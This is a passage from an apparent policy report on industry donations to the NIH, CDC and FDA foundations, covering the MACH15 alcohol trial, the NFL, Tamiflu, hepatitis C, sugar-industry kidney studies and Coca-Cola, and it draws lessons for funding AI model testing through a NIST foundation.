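The choice of participants also made harm harder to detect. The trial took people aged 50 or over with a high risk of heart disease, who had the most to gain if alcohol protected the heart. It excluded people with a history of alcohol or drug abuse, serious liver disease, or colon or liver cancer, as well as women who had received major treatment for breast cancer or whose mother or sister had. These exclusions protected volunteers, and an ethics board might have required some of them, but the trial would have found fewer harms than the same advice would cause among the general public.

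Two of the questions that executives had raised were settled in ways that suited them. Breast cancer was not a secondary outcome, and women with a close family history of it could not take part. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that the companies caused either decision. They argue that the process was biased whoever made the decisions, because the researchers and officials had to convince companies that the study served the companies' interests. A researcher in that position has a reason to avoid a design that would alarm the donor, even if the donor asks for nothing.

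The trial could have produced an unfavourable result, because its main statistical test could detect harm as well as benefit and a fatal cancer would have counted as a death. The greater danger was that the trial would correctly find fewer heart attacks and the industry could present this as proof that moderate drinking was healthy. The NIH's outside reviewers warned that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". MACH15 is therefore hard to classify as either outcome bias or agenda bias, because every measurement could have been made honestly while the choice of what to measure still shaped the answer to the question the public cared about.

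### The case for the trial

The researchers have stood by the integrity of their scientific decisions, and the protocol gives reasonable grounds for most of them. High-risk people have more heart attacks, so a trial that recruits them needs fewer participants and exposes fewer people to alcohol. Only a randomised trial could settle the matter, because observational studies had misled doctors before. In many such studies, women who took oestrogen after the menopause seemed to have less heart disease, but randomised trials later suggested that, if anything, the treatment increased strokes.

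A trial able to measure cancer risk would also have needed far more people and many more years. Studying heart disease first is reasonable if nobody can afford to study everything. But this defence doesn't justify the pitch, in which officials offered executives evidence for recommending alcohol as part of a healthy diet. A trial of heart disease and diabetes could not have supported such advice without good evidence on cancer.

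Some people also regretted losing the answer to whether moderate drinking prevents heart disease. MDLinx, a news site for doctors, argued that another large randomised trial would be needed to settle the question. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* describes a later review that reached no conclusion with high certainty, and whose panel thought such certainty unlikely without a randomised trial. There was reason to doubt that the US government would pay for one. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies, a British research and advocacy body, a former adviser to the alcohol institute's director said that spending so much public money on a possible good use of alcohol "would never fly".

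But another public funder, the European Research Council, is paying for a large alcohol trial, the University of Navarra Alumni Trialist Initiative. *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* describes the plan to enrol more than 10,000 regular drinkers in Spain, advise some to stop and others to drink moderately in a Mediterranean pattern, and follow them for four years. *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease* reports that the trial had recruited over 7,500 people by November 2025.

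The Spanish trial isn't a full replacement for MACH15. Recruitment started six years after MACH15 closed, and the trial's four years give cancers even less time to appear than MACH15 would have. It also tests whether people who already drink should stop, while MACH15 would have assigned a daily drink to some people who rarely drank. Still, the claim that only the alcohol industry would pay for a large trial was wrong. Closing MACH15 delayed an answer, but the working group doubted that anyone would have believed MACH15's results.

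### The football league's gift

In 2012 the NFL pledged $30 million to FNIH for research on medical conditions in athletes. The league called the gift unrestricted, and its commissioner, Roger Goodell, said the NIH would decide how to spend it. In 2013 the first $12 million went to two groups studying chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease that experts have linked to repeated blows to the head, according to 6abc's *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*.

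The next large project was a $16 million study of football and brain disease. The NIH chose Robert Stern, a Boston University researcher who had criticised the NFL, to lead it, and the NFL objected. A May 2016 report by Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee alleged that the league had pressed the NIH to move the project to researchers friendlier to the league. The NIH refused. The league then backed out of paying, and taxpayers covered the study, according to The Week's *Congressional report alleges NFL meddled with government brain disease study*.

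The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, said that the league had tried to use an unrestricted gift "as leverage to steer funding away from one of its critics". He noted that the league's research agreement gave it no say in choosing grant recipients. The committee's Democrats also faulted FNIH for failing to act properly as an intermediary between the league and the NIH. As the intermediary, FNIH should have dealt with the league's complaint itself.

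The league rejected the allegations. It said it had raised its concerns "through the appropriate channels", and that the NIH made all the funding decisions. HuffPost's *Bombshell Report* quotes a spokesman denying that the league had any "veto power" over the grant. Republicans in Congress asked for a review of the claims, and only one party's staff wrote the congressional report. A donor may also have a fair reason to question a researcher's impartiality. But the two sides seem to agree that the league knew who had won the grant, objected, and did not pay for the study.

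The NFL did not get its way on who ran the study, so the firewall formally held. The league had leverage because it had not yet paid all the money it had promised. The terms of the gift set no restrictions, but in practice the league could add one whenever a project came up for payment. Requiring donors to pay in full before anyone chooses the researchers would remove most of this leverage, though some donors would probably give less.

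The dispute still cost the NIH $16 million that it could have spent on other research. The NIH could absorb the loss because it had a budget of tens of billions of dollars, but $16 million is more than Congress gives CAISI in a year. If a donor to a NIST foundation withdrew a gift of that size after the centre chose a contractor the donor disliked, the centre would probably have to drop the tests.

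### Refusing drug companies' money

The NIH was planning a much larger partnership when the alcohol scandal broke. Its new programme on pain and opioid addiction, called HEAL, was to receive about $200 million from the government and about the same amount from drug companies. In March 2018 an advisory group recommended on ethical grounds that the NIH use only federal funds, and the agency agreed the following month, as Williams reports in *NIH Won’t Use Industry Money for Opioid Research Initiative*. KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Were Set To Team Up With NIH On Massive Opioid Study* (2018) called the decision an "abrupt shift".

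Industry donations posed a clear ethical problem. Companies had made and sold the opioids behind the crisis, and some were facing lawsuits over it. Companies that sold other treatments for pain or addiction had a stake in which ones the NIH chose to study. Even if the project had been well run, readers would have wondered whether the donors had bought goodwill.

The NIH continued to consult the industry. In 2019 it set up a committee to advise HEAL on new treatments, which included experts in drug and device development, bioethicists and patients' representatives, according to NIH's *New committee to help guide HEAL Initiative efforts to address pain* (2019). This gave it a way to get technical knowledge without making the research depend on donations. Advisers can still influence the research agenda, but they can't withdraw $200 million if the agency ignores them.

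AI testing would be harder to separate from developers in this way, because CAISSI depends on them for access to their models whether or not it takes their money.

### What the institute's emails showed

The working group also looked at the alcohol institute's wider research portfolio for signs of industry influence. It noticed less funding for some kinds of research relevant to alcohol policy, but concluded that such portfolios often change over time. Mitchell and colleagues thought this conclusion too generous, given what the emails had shown about the institute's decisions.

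In *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, Mitchell and McCambridge (2023) followed up with freedom of information requests for three senior institute officials' correspondence with industry. They received 4,784 pages covering 2013 to 2020. Excluding emails solely about MACH15, they identified 43 staff members who had dealt with 15 companies and industry groups or discussed those dealings internally.

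Some exchanges went beyond sharing research. While the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was preparing a report on harmful drinking, an institute leader advised a Diageo representative on how to present the industry's objections. Diageo disliked the report's working title, "Drinking Lives Away", and in December 2014 the leader told the company that one of the main authors would let the leader choose a new one, and asked, "Any thoughts?" In January 2016 an alcohol executive complained that Britain's new drinking guideline was "truly crazy", and an institute leader arranged a call the same day, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies.

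Another email, released during the MACH15 controversy, is more direct evidence of agenda bias. In it, the institute's director appeared to assure an industry executive that the institute would not fund more research on alcohol marketing by David Jernigan, a public health researcher, and his colleagues. If the director kept that promise, the industry would have influenced the research agenda without giving any money for it, so a rule on donations would not have covered it.

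Critics of the industry wrote the study, and they searched for emails to and from industry addresses, so they could not compare these contacts with the institute's dealings with public health groups. The friendly emails show that the relationships behind MACH15 extended beyond one trial, and that some officials were helping companies with matters far outside medical research, but they don't prove that officials changed a grant.

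### A partnership with fewer conflicts

Most FNIH projects have not caused this kind of trouble. In 2014, the Accelerating Medicines Partnership brought together the NIH, the FDA, ten drug companies and several charities to look for biological targets for new drugs. It started with Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus.

The companies helped pay for this research and, unlike the alcohol companies in MACH15, had a formal role in planning it. Their scientists sat with NIH scientists on the committees that steered each project. The partnership looks worse than the alcohol trial by the usual standard of a firewall between funders and research.

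Yet the donors had little reason to want a wrong answer. A drug company that pursues a false target can lose years of work and a lot of money. The partners were also competitors, so none would have welcomed a project that favoured another's products. They agreed to release the data publicly, which let outsiders check the results. The project also tested no company's existing product. In MACH15, by contrast, all five donors sold alcohol and would have gained from the same finding.

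These incentives protected the research findings better than the choice of research questions. Companies prefer to work on diseases with a large market, and the partnership began with several of those. The absence of a scandal also does not show that nobody influenced the research, since the alcohol emails became public only because reporters and investigators went looking.

AI developers might jointly pay for better ways to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and each would benefit from a reliable method. But a test of a donor's own model resembles MACH15, because the donor's product is being evaluated and the donor clearly prefers one result. Even rival developers could share an interest in tests that make the whole industry look safe.

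### The rules NIH changed

The NIH announced its reforms in December 2018. Agency staff must make the final decisions about a trial's design and analysis. Outside scientists may no longer help write funding announcements, and staff must present each announcement at a public meeting before issuing it. The NIH also said it would publish records of the workshops it holds to plan new funding, and told its programme staff not to advocate for particular scientists.

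An institute that wants FNIH's help must now also describe its earlier contacts with potential donors, including how often they met. Reviewers must weigh the size of a gift, any restrictions on it, the donor's mission and the chance that the donor expects something in return. The NIH also promised to keep a central record of donors that any institute had turned down for non-scientific reasons, so that those donors could not quietly approach another institute.

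The new review form has ten criteria, each worth one point, and two of them would have been weak protection in the MACH15 alcohol trial. One relies on the institute's director to confirm that a project is a priority and that staff followed the right procedures in approaching partners, but in MACH15 senior staff at the institute were breaking those procedures. The other allows a conflict of interest if the institute has proposed "adequate management" of it. None of the criteria covers whether the study's design would be equally able to find a result that the donor disliked.

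The rule on final decisions would not have helped much either, because no company had the power to decide the design of MACH15. Officials and researchers made those decisions while trying to win the companies' support. The requirement for public meetings is more promising, since rival researchers and critics could have spotted the narrow choice of outcomes years before anyone enrolled.

All these reforms, like the ban on soliciting donations, apply to the agency's staff, but a foundation's fundraisers may approach companies freely. If FNIH's staff had given the same presentations to alcohol executives in 2014, the fundraising itself would have been legal, and the pressure to offer a study design that appealed to them would have been just as strong.

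There is little evidence on whether the reforms work. KFF Health News' *Rocked By Alcohol-Industry Ethics Scandal, NIH To Evaluate All Private Donations* (2018) reported that the NIH had told its institutes to check their partnerships from the previous two years, but the agency does not appear to have published an evaluation of the results. The alcohol institute's emails provide partial and rather discouraging evidence. In September 2018, three months after the trial closed, one of the institute's leaders sent a spirits industry representative a medical society's statement on alcohol and cancer, and praised it for not "jumping on the prohibitionist soapbox". The representative later received a draft programme for an international conference on alcohol and cancer, and spoke there in May 2019, five months after the NIH announced its new rules. The rules did not forbid such contacts, because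 no donation was involved.

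## Conflicts at the CDC foundation

CDC advises doctors on whom to test and what to prescribe, and the law occasionally makes its recommendations binding. A company can profit from that advice without paying for a clinical trial. Most of the disputed gifts to the CDC Foundation were much smaller than the alcohol industry's pledge to FNIH, and they paid for campaigns, screening programmes and field studies. Nobody appears to have investigated them with the access that the NIH's working group had to the alcohol institute's emails. In most cases, the public record therefore shows a gift, the donor's stake and a CDC decision that suited the donor, but no document that connects the gift to the decision.

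### Drug makers and CDC's advice

In February 2015 the medical journal BMJ reported that Roche, which makes the flu drug Tamiflu, had given the foundation money for CDC's "Take 3" flu campaign. The campaign told people to take antiviral drugs if a doctor prescribed them. MinnPost's *Revelations of CDC's industry funding raise questions about some of its decisions* (2015) puts the gift at $193,000. But the foundation, quoted in an earlier MinnPost article (2015), said Roche gave $198,000, the foundation charged a 13.5 per cent fee, and CDC received $174,800 for research on messages about preventing and treating flu.

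The CDC and the FDA disagreed about Tamiflu. The FDA had concluded that the trial data it reviewed did not support the claim that the drug saves lives or keeps people out of hospital. *Lenzer documents citation bias in CDC statements on the use of antivirals* (2015), from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, credits the BMJ article with showing that the CDC cited the evidence selectively. The CDC's support was valuable to Roche, whose subsidiary Genentech pointed to the CDC's recommendation in its *Response to Cochrane's Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data* after that independent review questioned the drug.

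The case that Roche's gift influenced CDC's advice on Tamiflu is weak, because the gift was tiny for an agency of CDC's size and no published evidence shows that it changed CDC's view of the drug. But Roche paid for work on how to phrase the advice, when the disputed question was whether the advice was right. This is a small example of agenda bias, and it could have happened even if everyone at CDC sincerely believed in the drug.

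Companies gave far more for work on hepatitis C, a liver infection. In 2010 CDC and the foundation set up the Viral Hepatitis Action Coalition to support research and promote wider testing and treatment. By 2015 industry had given it more than $26 million through the foundation. The coalition's corporate members included Gilead, Merck, AbbVie and Quest Diagnostics, all of which sold tests or treatments for the disease. Genentech, which also had products for hepatitis C, earmarked $600,000 in 2012 for CDC's efforts to expand testing and treatment.

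That same year, CDC recommended that everyone born between 1945 and 1965 have a hepatitis C test. In a second BMJ investigation, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, Lenzer (2015) questioned the science behind such broad screening. Nine of the 34 outside experts who wrote and reviewed the recommendation had disclosed personal financial ties to the manufacturers, separate from the gifts. The timing and the overlap of interests are good reasons for suspicion, but they would look the same if CDC had reached its conclusion on the evidence and companies had then paid to promote it.

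A hepatitis campaigner defended the gifts in *CDC Hepatitis C section Under Fire*, published by the patient advocacy group NATAP. The campaigner saw no sign that CDC had acted improperly, and blamed Congress and the White House for giving the hepatitis section so little that it "could do nothing" without the foundation's money. If that was true, the section could not risk annoying its donors. Companies also had a reason to fund the section because they had hepatitis products to sell, and a neglected disease with no profitable drug would not have attracted a coalition of corporate donors. Jerome Hoffman, an emeritus medical professor who criticized the gifts, also held the government responsible, telling the BMJ that asking CDC to behave more ethically was pointless unless the government changed the rules.

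Other drug makers made similar gifts. Pfizer, which makes an antifungal drug, gave $3.4 million from 2016 for a programme against cryptococcal disease, a fungal infection. Biogen, which sells a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, gave $750,000 in fiscal 2018 for a programme to screen newborns for it. Merck's gift of about $1 million to prevent deaths in pregnancy and childbirth was less obviously linked to its sales. Patients may well have benefited from all three programmes. A company's commercial interest can coincide with the public's, but it still affects which diseases get attention.

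A much smaller gift is closer to paying for a safety test. Exponent, a firm that does research for the pesticide industry, gave the foundation $60,000 for a study meant to prove two pesticides safe, according to a 2011 news report cited in U.S. Right to Know's *Citizen Petition to CDC* (2019). James O'Callaghan, a researcher at the federal institute for workplace safety, called the foundation a "professional money-laundering facility" that took projects from anyone. That was one employee's opinion, and the foundation's written rules require CDC's approval for every project. But a developer that paid a NIST foundation to test the developer's model would be making the same kind of gift as Exponent.

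### The sugar industry and kidney disease

By 2014 an unexplained kidney disease had killed an estimated 20,000 people in Central America, many of them young men who worked in the sugar fields. Most scientists suspected a combination of dehydration from hard labour in the heat and exposure to toxins such as pesticides. If the work was causing the disease, employers could face large compensation claims. The sugar producers denied any direct connection.

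That year, producers agreed to pay for three CDC studies through the foundation. A regional association gave $1.05 million for a study of workplace causes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *CDC launches industry-financed studies of deadly kidney disease in Central America*. Nicaragua's producers gave $675,000 for a study of genetic causes and another of early kidney damage in adolescents. Boston University researchers led by Daniel Brooks had proposed the work to the CDC before the industry funded it, and there was no open competition for the grants.

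On paper, the studies were fairly well protected from industry influence. Brooks and CDC would control their design and conduct, no industry employee would join the team, and the researchers would publish whatever they found. Catharina Wesseling, an epidemiologist who led a rival scientific group, objected to the lack of competition and said "there's still an indirect link". Ethicists who looked at the arrangement saw a risk of conflict of interest but thought such partnerships could support vital research that might otherwise go unfunded.

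The team's findings do not look like outcome bias. The team had already linked the disease to work in the cane fields in an earlier study that Nicaragua's sugar producers helped fund. According to Chedekel's *Study Finds Occupational Link in Kidney Disease Epidemic among Sugarcane Workers*, a World Bank ombudsman managed the money and held the research contract. The team's later papers also reflected poorly on the industry, regardless of who funded them. *High prevalence of chronic kidney disease of unknown etiology among workers* (Keogh, Leibler and colleagues, 2022) found the disease in about 14 per cent of Salvadoran cane workers after adjusting for age, the highest rate of any group in the study. The rate among Nicaraguan cane workers was below 1 per cent, but the companies there test kidney function before hiring, so sick workers never entered the sample.

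Critics had a better case about the choice of research questions. The producers wanted more research into what caused the disease. Wesseling and others thought the evidence on heat and dehydration was already strong enough to act on, and in 2014 two nonprofits allied with them won several million dollars from a Dutch lottery to test whether more water, rest and shade would protect workers. Unlike a search for genetic causes, that study could have led to changes in the fields within a few harvests. Even an honest search for genetic causes helped the industry by keeping the cause of the disease in question. Six years later, Wesseling, Glaser and colleagues (2020) were still arguing in *Chronic kidney disease of non-traditional origin in Mesoamerica* that the evidence justified immediate preventive action.

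However, the questions that suited the donors were also good scientific questions. *Kidney health among adolescents living in a high-risk region for CKDu* (Vences Brown, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 568 young Nicaraguans. Those who had recently worked in sugar cane had roughly twice the odds of mildly reduced kidney function, but most of those with a larger reduction did no manual labour in the heat. Something besides work seems to damage kidneys early in life. It is therefore hard to say whether the sugar money distorted the research agenda or paid for research that others were neglecting.

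CrossFit's *Sugar Industry Funds Inconclusive CDC Investigation Into Sugar Industry Deaths* (2019) charged more specifically that the team had not measured exposure to sugary drinks or farm chemicals. CrossFit campaigned against the soft drink industry and was then suing over the foundations' donor reports. Richard Johnson, the scientist whose theory about sugary drinks CrossFit relied on, commented under the article that population studies had not yet clearly linked the drinks to the epidemic. Keogh and colleagues later planned to examine farm chemicals alongside heat and heavy metals. CrossFit also found that the foundation's 2014 report omitted the $675,000 gift and left out the amount and restrictions of the larger one.

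Turning the money down would have had drawbacks. *Researchers' Perceived Challenges in Studying Chronic Kidney Disease of Nontraditional Etiology* describes interviews in which scientists complained of a shortage of impartial funding, as well as interference by the sugar industry and some governments. Some worked with charity or industry money, and some paid their own costs.

The industry continued to support the Boston team after the CDC project. In 2017 the regional association gave the university another $900,000, this time directly and without restrictions, according to Boston University School of Public Health's *Continuing Search for Causes of Kidney Disease in Central America* (2017). The NIH gave the team $3.5 million at about the same time. *Ethical considerations for genetic research in low-income countries* describes a genetic study of more than 1,500 workers that began with money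 from "private and foundation sources" and now has an NIH grant. If those sources included the sugar producers, as seems likely, a private gift helped start research that is now publicly funded.

### CDC's statements about commercial support

While the foundation was taking these gifts, CDC was telling doctors that it "does not accept commercial support". In another common disclaimer, it said that CDC, its planners and its experts had "no financial interests or other relationships with the manufacturers of commercial products". When Lenzer asked about the wording in 2015, CDC's director, Tom Frieden, did not answer that question. He wrote in an email, posted in full on Lenzer's website, that partnerships let CDC "do more, faster" and that the agency took "a hard, close look" at possible conflicts before accepting money.

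On 5 November 2019, U.S. Right to Know, Public Citizen and three other groups petitioned CDC to stop using the disclaimers, remove existing ones, correct the articles that carried them and disclose any relevant corporate gifts. Web searches in October had found the longer disclaimer about 254 times on CDC's site and the shorter one about 94 times. Yet the foundation had told U.S. Right to Know that it took $79.6 million from companies in fiscal 2014 to 2018, and $161 million since it began work in 1995, about a fifth of everything it had raised.

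CDC does not appear to have published a formal reply. Its press office had already conceded the main point on 2 October, when it wrote in an email that the agency "has, can, and does accept commercial support". The foundation is legally separate, so CDC could have argued that it took money from a charity and not from companies, but its press office did not. CDC may also have meant only that no company had paid for the particular webinar or article, but a doctor reading the disclaimer had no way to know that.

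CDC was open about the foundation. In January 2019 the agency's web page *CDC Foundation* described its work with corporations. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a piece of advice would see the disclaimer and probably not the web page. James Love, whose group Knowledge Ecology International joined the petition, argued in Public Citizen's *Groups to CDC* that even a little corporate money reduces public trust in the agency. A false denial probably does more damage than the money. CAISSI could make the same mistake by writing on a test report that no developer had paid it, when a developer had paid the foundation that hired the testers.

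### Coca-Cola's friends at CDC

Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation more than $1 million between 2010 and 2015, mainly to prevent chronic diseases abroad. The company also had friendly contacts inside CDC, which *Public Meets Private* (Maani Hessari, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) studied through freedom of information requests. U.S. Right to Know, which Ruskin helps run, filed ten requests in 2016 and 2017. It asked for messages between named staff at CDC or the foundation and people at Coca-Cola or at an industry-funded research institute founded by a Coca-Cola executive. Three of the requests produced 86 emails. CDC withheld another 102 pages as confidential business information.

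The most damaging exchange dates from June 2015. Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization (WHO), had supported restrictions on sugary soft drinks. Alex Malaspina, a former Coca-Cola executive, called this a serious threat "to our business" and asked Barbara Bowman, director of CDC's division for heart disease and stroke, how to start a conversation with the WHO. Bowman replied the same day and suggested people connected with Bill Gates, Michael Bloomberg and the US government's AIDS programme. Malaspina had offered Bowman introductions the previous autumn, and the two had then dined with Coca-Cola executives.

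Other emails show ordinary lobbying. Coca-Cola staff sent CDC officials research the company had funded, including a paper arguing that earlier studies had overstated the link between sugary drinks and diabetes. One CDC official told a Coca-Cola executive that a colleague was "very interested in working at Coca-Cola", and the executive promised to pass on the colleague's CV. CAISSI's staff could easily come to want jobs at the AI companies they deal with.

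None of the published emails shows that a gift to the foundation bought this access. The clearest connection is a planned visit to Coca-Cola's headquarters, where CDC staff would discuss "collaborations between the CDC Foundation and Coca Cola". Maani Hessari and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is incomplete and may not represent the two organisations' wider dealings. A Louisiana university released emails to and from a CDC official that CDC had not provided, so the sample may also be missing important messages. In February 2018, U.S. Right to Know sued CDC over six requests, according to its *Study Shows Coca-Cola's Efforts to Influence CDC on Diet and Obesity* (2019).

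Personal ties to Coca-Cola explain the emails at least as well as donations do. *Conflicts of interest compromise US public health agency's mission, say scientists* (Lenzer, 2016) reports that Bowman had worked for the company as a nutritionist before joining CDC in 1992, and left CDC in June 2016, days after the connection became public. Michael Pratt, another senior CDC official, had led research paid for by Coca-Cola. That August, an anonymous group of CDC scientists complained to the director's office that "outside parties and rogue interests" were shaping the agency's mission, citing both officials' ties as examples. Refusing Coca-Cola's gifts would not have ended these relationships. Stricter rules on personal conflicts might have, but they would not have affected Roche's gift, which did not require any official to have a personal stake.

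### How the foundation screens gifts

In its defence, the foundation says that CDC stays in charge of the science. Its *Public-Private Partnerships and Conflict of Interest Guidelines* require a CDC scientist to write the outline of every project, even when the idea comes from a company. Managers at each level of CDC, up to the director's office, then review the outline, and any of them can reject it. The foundation's executives then check it for conflicts of interest. A project may not endorse a product, and its results must not be "intended for direct monetary benefit for the partner". Each donor signs an agreement that CDC controls the content, and payment cannot depend on a favourable result.

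CDC also classes some donors as "prohibited sources", including companies that do business with the agency and those that can use its work to promote their own business. Roche seems to fit this category, because its subsidiary used CDC's recommendation to defend Tamiflu. CDC may still accept money from prohibited sources after checking carefully for conflicts. The ban on projects "intended" to benefit a donor is also narrow, because nearly any screening programme has a public health purpose, even though it can also lead to many test sales.

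These rules would have prevented some of the problems with the alcohol trial, which researchers and NIH officials developed with industry before the NIH's foundation became formally involved. They offer less protection against agenda bias. Before approving a project, the CDC foundation's executives ask whether they can raise money for it. This is sensible for a charity without a large endowment, but a project that every reviewer at CDC considers important can fail because the executives expect no donor to fund it.

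CDC's own guidance is stricter about some industries. Under its 2014 principles, staff are not to work with a company whose product makes people ill or kills them "when used as directed". In 2016, a CDC working group urged the agency to refuse tobacco money. Maani Hessari and colleagues think the contacts with Coca-Cola may have broken the 2014 principles. The foundation still recorded further gifts from the company in 2016 and 2017.

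### Less company money since the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic made the foundation much larger. It had raised about $810 million by September 2019, and the CDC Foundation's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* puts the total at more than $2.60 billion by June 2025. The emergency fund that bought protective equipment and hired health workers is the best argument for having such a foundation. Donors also had little control over how the fund was spent, because they gave for a broad purpose before anyone knew exactly what the money would need to buy. An emergency fund for AI testing could work the same way if donors could not choose which model was tested or for which danger.

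Companies gave the foundation an average of almost $16 million a year in fiscal 2014 to 2018, but $5.1 million in the year to June 2025. That was about 3 per cent of the $176.8 million the foundation received that year. Governments provided $98.8 million, more than half. Much of the government money pays for staff the foundation places in state and local health departments, including more than 200 people working on drug overdoses.

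Charitable foundations gave $63.2 million, twelve times as much as companies. If any private donors now shape the agenda of CDC's foundation, they are probably philanthropists, who rarely sell a product that CDC might recommend but often have firm views about which diseases matter most. For example, the Gates Foundation committed $2 million to a nutrition survey in Burkina Faso, according to CDC Foundation records from fiscal 2020. That may have been an excellent use of the money, but the donor chose which country and question to study.

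Disclosure has improved too. The foundation's 2025 report lists donors with the amount and restriction of each gift, down to one of $1.05. CDC (2026) lists the restricted gifts it received from the foundation in fiscal 2025, with the project, the CDC centre and the sum. Readers can sometimes trace a donation by comparing the two lists. For example, the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies biological samples to laboratories, gave $573,691 for a programme on emerging infections, and the same programme appears on CDC's list. But CDC's list does not name the original donors, so a reader has to know that the foundation's report exists and match the projects by title.

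Since the 2019 petition, there appear to have been no public disputes over company gifts comparable to those over Tamiflu or the sugar industry. This may be partly because corporate donations have fallen. As with FNIH's quieter projects, the absence of a scandal is only weak evidence that the rules are working.

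## The FDA foundation and money from regulated companies

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, so a drug company that gives to the Reagan-Udall Foundation may be supporting the agency that is reviewing its next product. In KCUR's *FDA To Fund Controversial Research Foundation*, an NPR story from 2012, Francesca Grifo of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, contrasted the FDA, which "makes regulatory decisions", with the NIH and CDC, which Grifo called research agencies. This overstates the difference for CDC, whose advice on hepatitis C could sell many tests, although CDC cannot keep a company's product off the market.

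A company could hope that a regulator's foundation would lead to kinder treatment of its own product or lower standards of evidence for all products. Critics in 2007 worried mainly about standards. Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to the FDA on 1 November that year and asked it to stop creating the foundation. FDA Law Blog's *Rep. DeLauro Requests that FDA Cease Activities to Create the Reagan-Udall Foundation* (2007) quotes the letter, which is mainly about biomarkers. In a trial, researchers can measure a biomarker, such as a cholesterol level, instead of the outcome patients care about, such as a heart attack. This makes trials quicker and cheaper, but a drug can improve the biomarker without helping the patient. DeLauro feared that the foundation would recommend poor biomarkers. According to The Gray Sheet's *Reagan-Udall pushback* (2007), she also saw "enormous" potential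 for research the foundation had endorsed to put pressure on FDA staff.

Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, replied that the agency deserved applause for working with industry on the big problems of drug development, and called it "absurd" to accuse either of trying to lower standards. The Reagan-Udall Foundation states in its conflict of interest policy that it takes no part in regulatory matters and gives the FDA no advice on policy. That is a good answer to the fear of favours for one product, but a weaker answer to DeLauro's concern, because people who shape the accepted way of measuring whether drugs work can influence the FDA's decisions without taking part in them.

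By 2012, Grifo no longer seemed to oppose the foundation outright, but wanted it to set up any research with industry very carefully and to prove, by operating openly, that its safeguards worked.

### A decade with little money

DeLauro chaired the House subcommittee that funds the FDA. The FDA's choice of board members made the dispute worse. On 15 November 2007 it named to the board Tachi Yamada, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health programme and had earlier led research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. The same day, a Senate committee published a report on claims that GlaxoSmithKline had intimidated a researcher who questioned the safety of its drug Avandia. The report discussed emails from Yamada. In Vivo Blog's *Congress Has Lump of Coal for FDA* (2008) called the timing "disastrous". In December Congress gave the FDA nearly $1.73 billion and barred it from giving any of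 it to the foundation, according to FDAnews' *Appropriations Bill Bans Funds for Reagan-Udall Foundation* (2007).

When it published its bylaws in 2009, the Reagan-Udall Foundation said it would accept nothing from FDA-regulated companies or their trade associations until it had written more detailed policies on gifts. It had no office and no full-time staff. Board members gave their own money and collected $64,000 from medical groups.

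In 2010 Reagan-Udall's board accepted $150,000 from the PhRMA Foundation, a nonprofit that drug companies fund. The grant let Reagan-Udall employ its executive director full time, and it did not break the rule against using company money for running costs because the donor was a nonprofit. Garry Neil, a Johnson & Johnson executive, chaired the PhRMA Foundation's board and sat on Reagan-Udall's. Neil told NPR that the donor was a philanthropic organisation that funded good science, but Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen doubted that it would ever act against its funders' interests. There is no sign that the grant influenced a project, but it shows that company money can easily satisfy a rule based on donors' legal form when it comes through a nonprofit.

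Political changes in Congress made FDA funding possible in 2012. That spring the FDA had still not transferred any money, according to The Tan Sheet's *DeLauro Presses Hamburg On FDA's Reagan-Udall Funding* (2012), and DeLauro was asking why the foundation should have guaranteed funds when other nonprofits had to compete. The foundation had won its first research grants the year before, including $1 million from the Gates Foundation to study how to evaluate combinations of tuberculosis drugs. It was also late in providing the openness it had promised, as its website went up only in March 2012 and it had not yet held the annual public meeting its bylaws required.

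In October 2018, STAT's *Questions about funding and purpose loom over a foundation Congress created* reported that the foundation had raised just under $15 million in its first decade. FNIH has averaged more than three times that amount a year.

Caution about conflicts explains why the foundation had little money in its first few years, since Congress had blocked public money and the board had refused companies' money, but it explains the later years less well. Nearly all of the $15 million must have arrived after 2010, or roughly $2 million a year, some of it from the FDA. In Vivo Blog had reported in 2008 that industry broadly supported the foundation, but companies evidently didn't support it enough to give much. They had some reason not to, since better methods for judging drugs help a donor's rivals as much as the donor, and companies already pay the FDA fees to review their products.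 The early fight may also have permanently discouraged some donors, though nobody seems to have measured that.

In 2025 the Reagan-Udall Foundation took in about $4 from outside the FDA for every dollar of the agency's direct support, far below the $67 average for research foundations. A NIST foundation may therefore not raise tens of millions of dollars a year.

### Income and projects in 2025

The Reagan-Udall Foundation's 2025 annual report puts its income at $8.8 million and divides it by source:

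| Source | Share of income |
|---|---|
| Regulated companies, for studies that the FDA required | 39% |
| FDA, for projects | 28% |
| FDA, direct support | 14% |
| Nonprofits and unregulated companies, for projects | 9% |
| Regulated companies, for other projects | 4% |
| Regulated companies, for an awards dinner | 3% |
| Other organisations, for the awards dinner | 2% |
| Investments | 1% |

Regulated companies therefore supplied 46 per cent, or about $4.1 million, slightly more than the FDA's 42 per cent. The FDA's direct support fell from $1.65 million in 2024 to $1.25 million, the legal minimum.

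Most of the foundation's projects were for the FDA. At the agency's request, it brought together nearly 200 people to plan how to make fruit and vegetables safer. It held a public meeting on fluoride tablets and drops for children, which drew more than 4,000 written comments. It also runs a website that helps seriously ill patients and their doctors obtain experimental treatments.

Companies paid for work on subjects closer to their business. Two grocery chains, Ahold Delhaize USA and H-E-B, funded a discussion of how the private sector might voluntarily align the nutrition ratings that shoppers see. The drug company BeOne Medicines, the drug industry's trade association PhRMA, and a charity paid for a one-year fellow who worked alongside foundation and FDA staff. The 2009 bylaws bar employees of regulated companies from such fellowships but do not bar the companies from funding them. AI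 developers could likewise fund the fellowship proposed for a NIST foundation.

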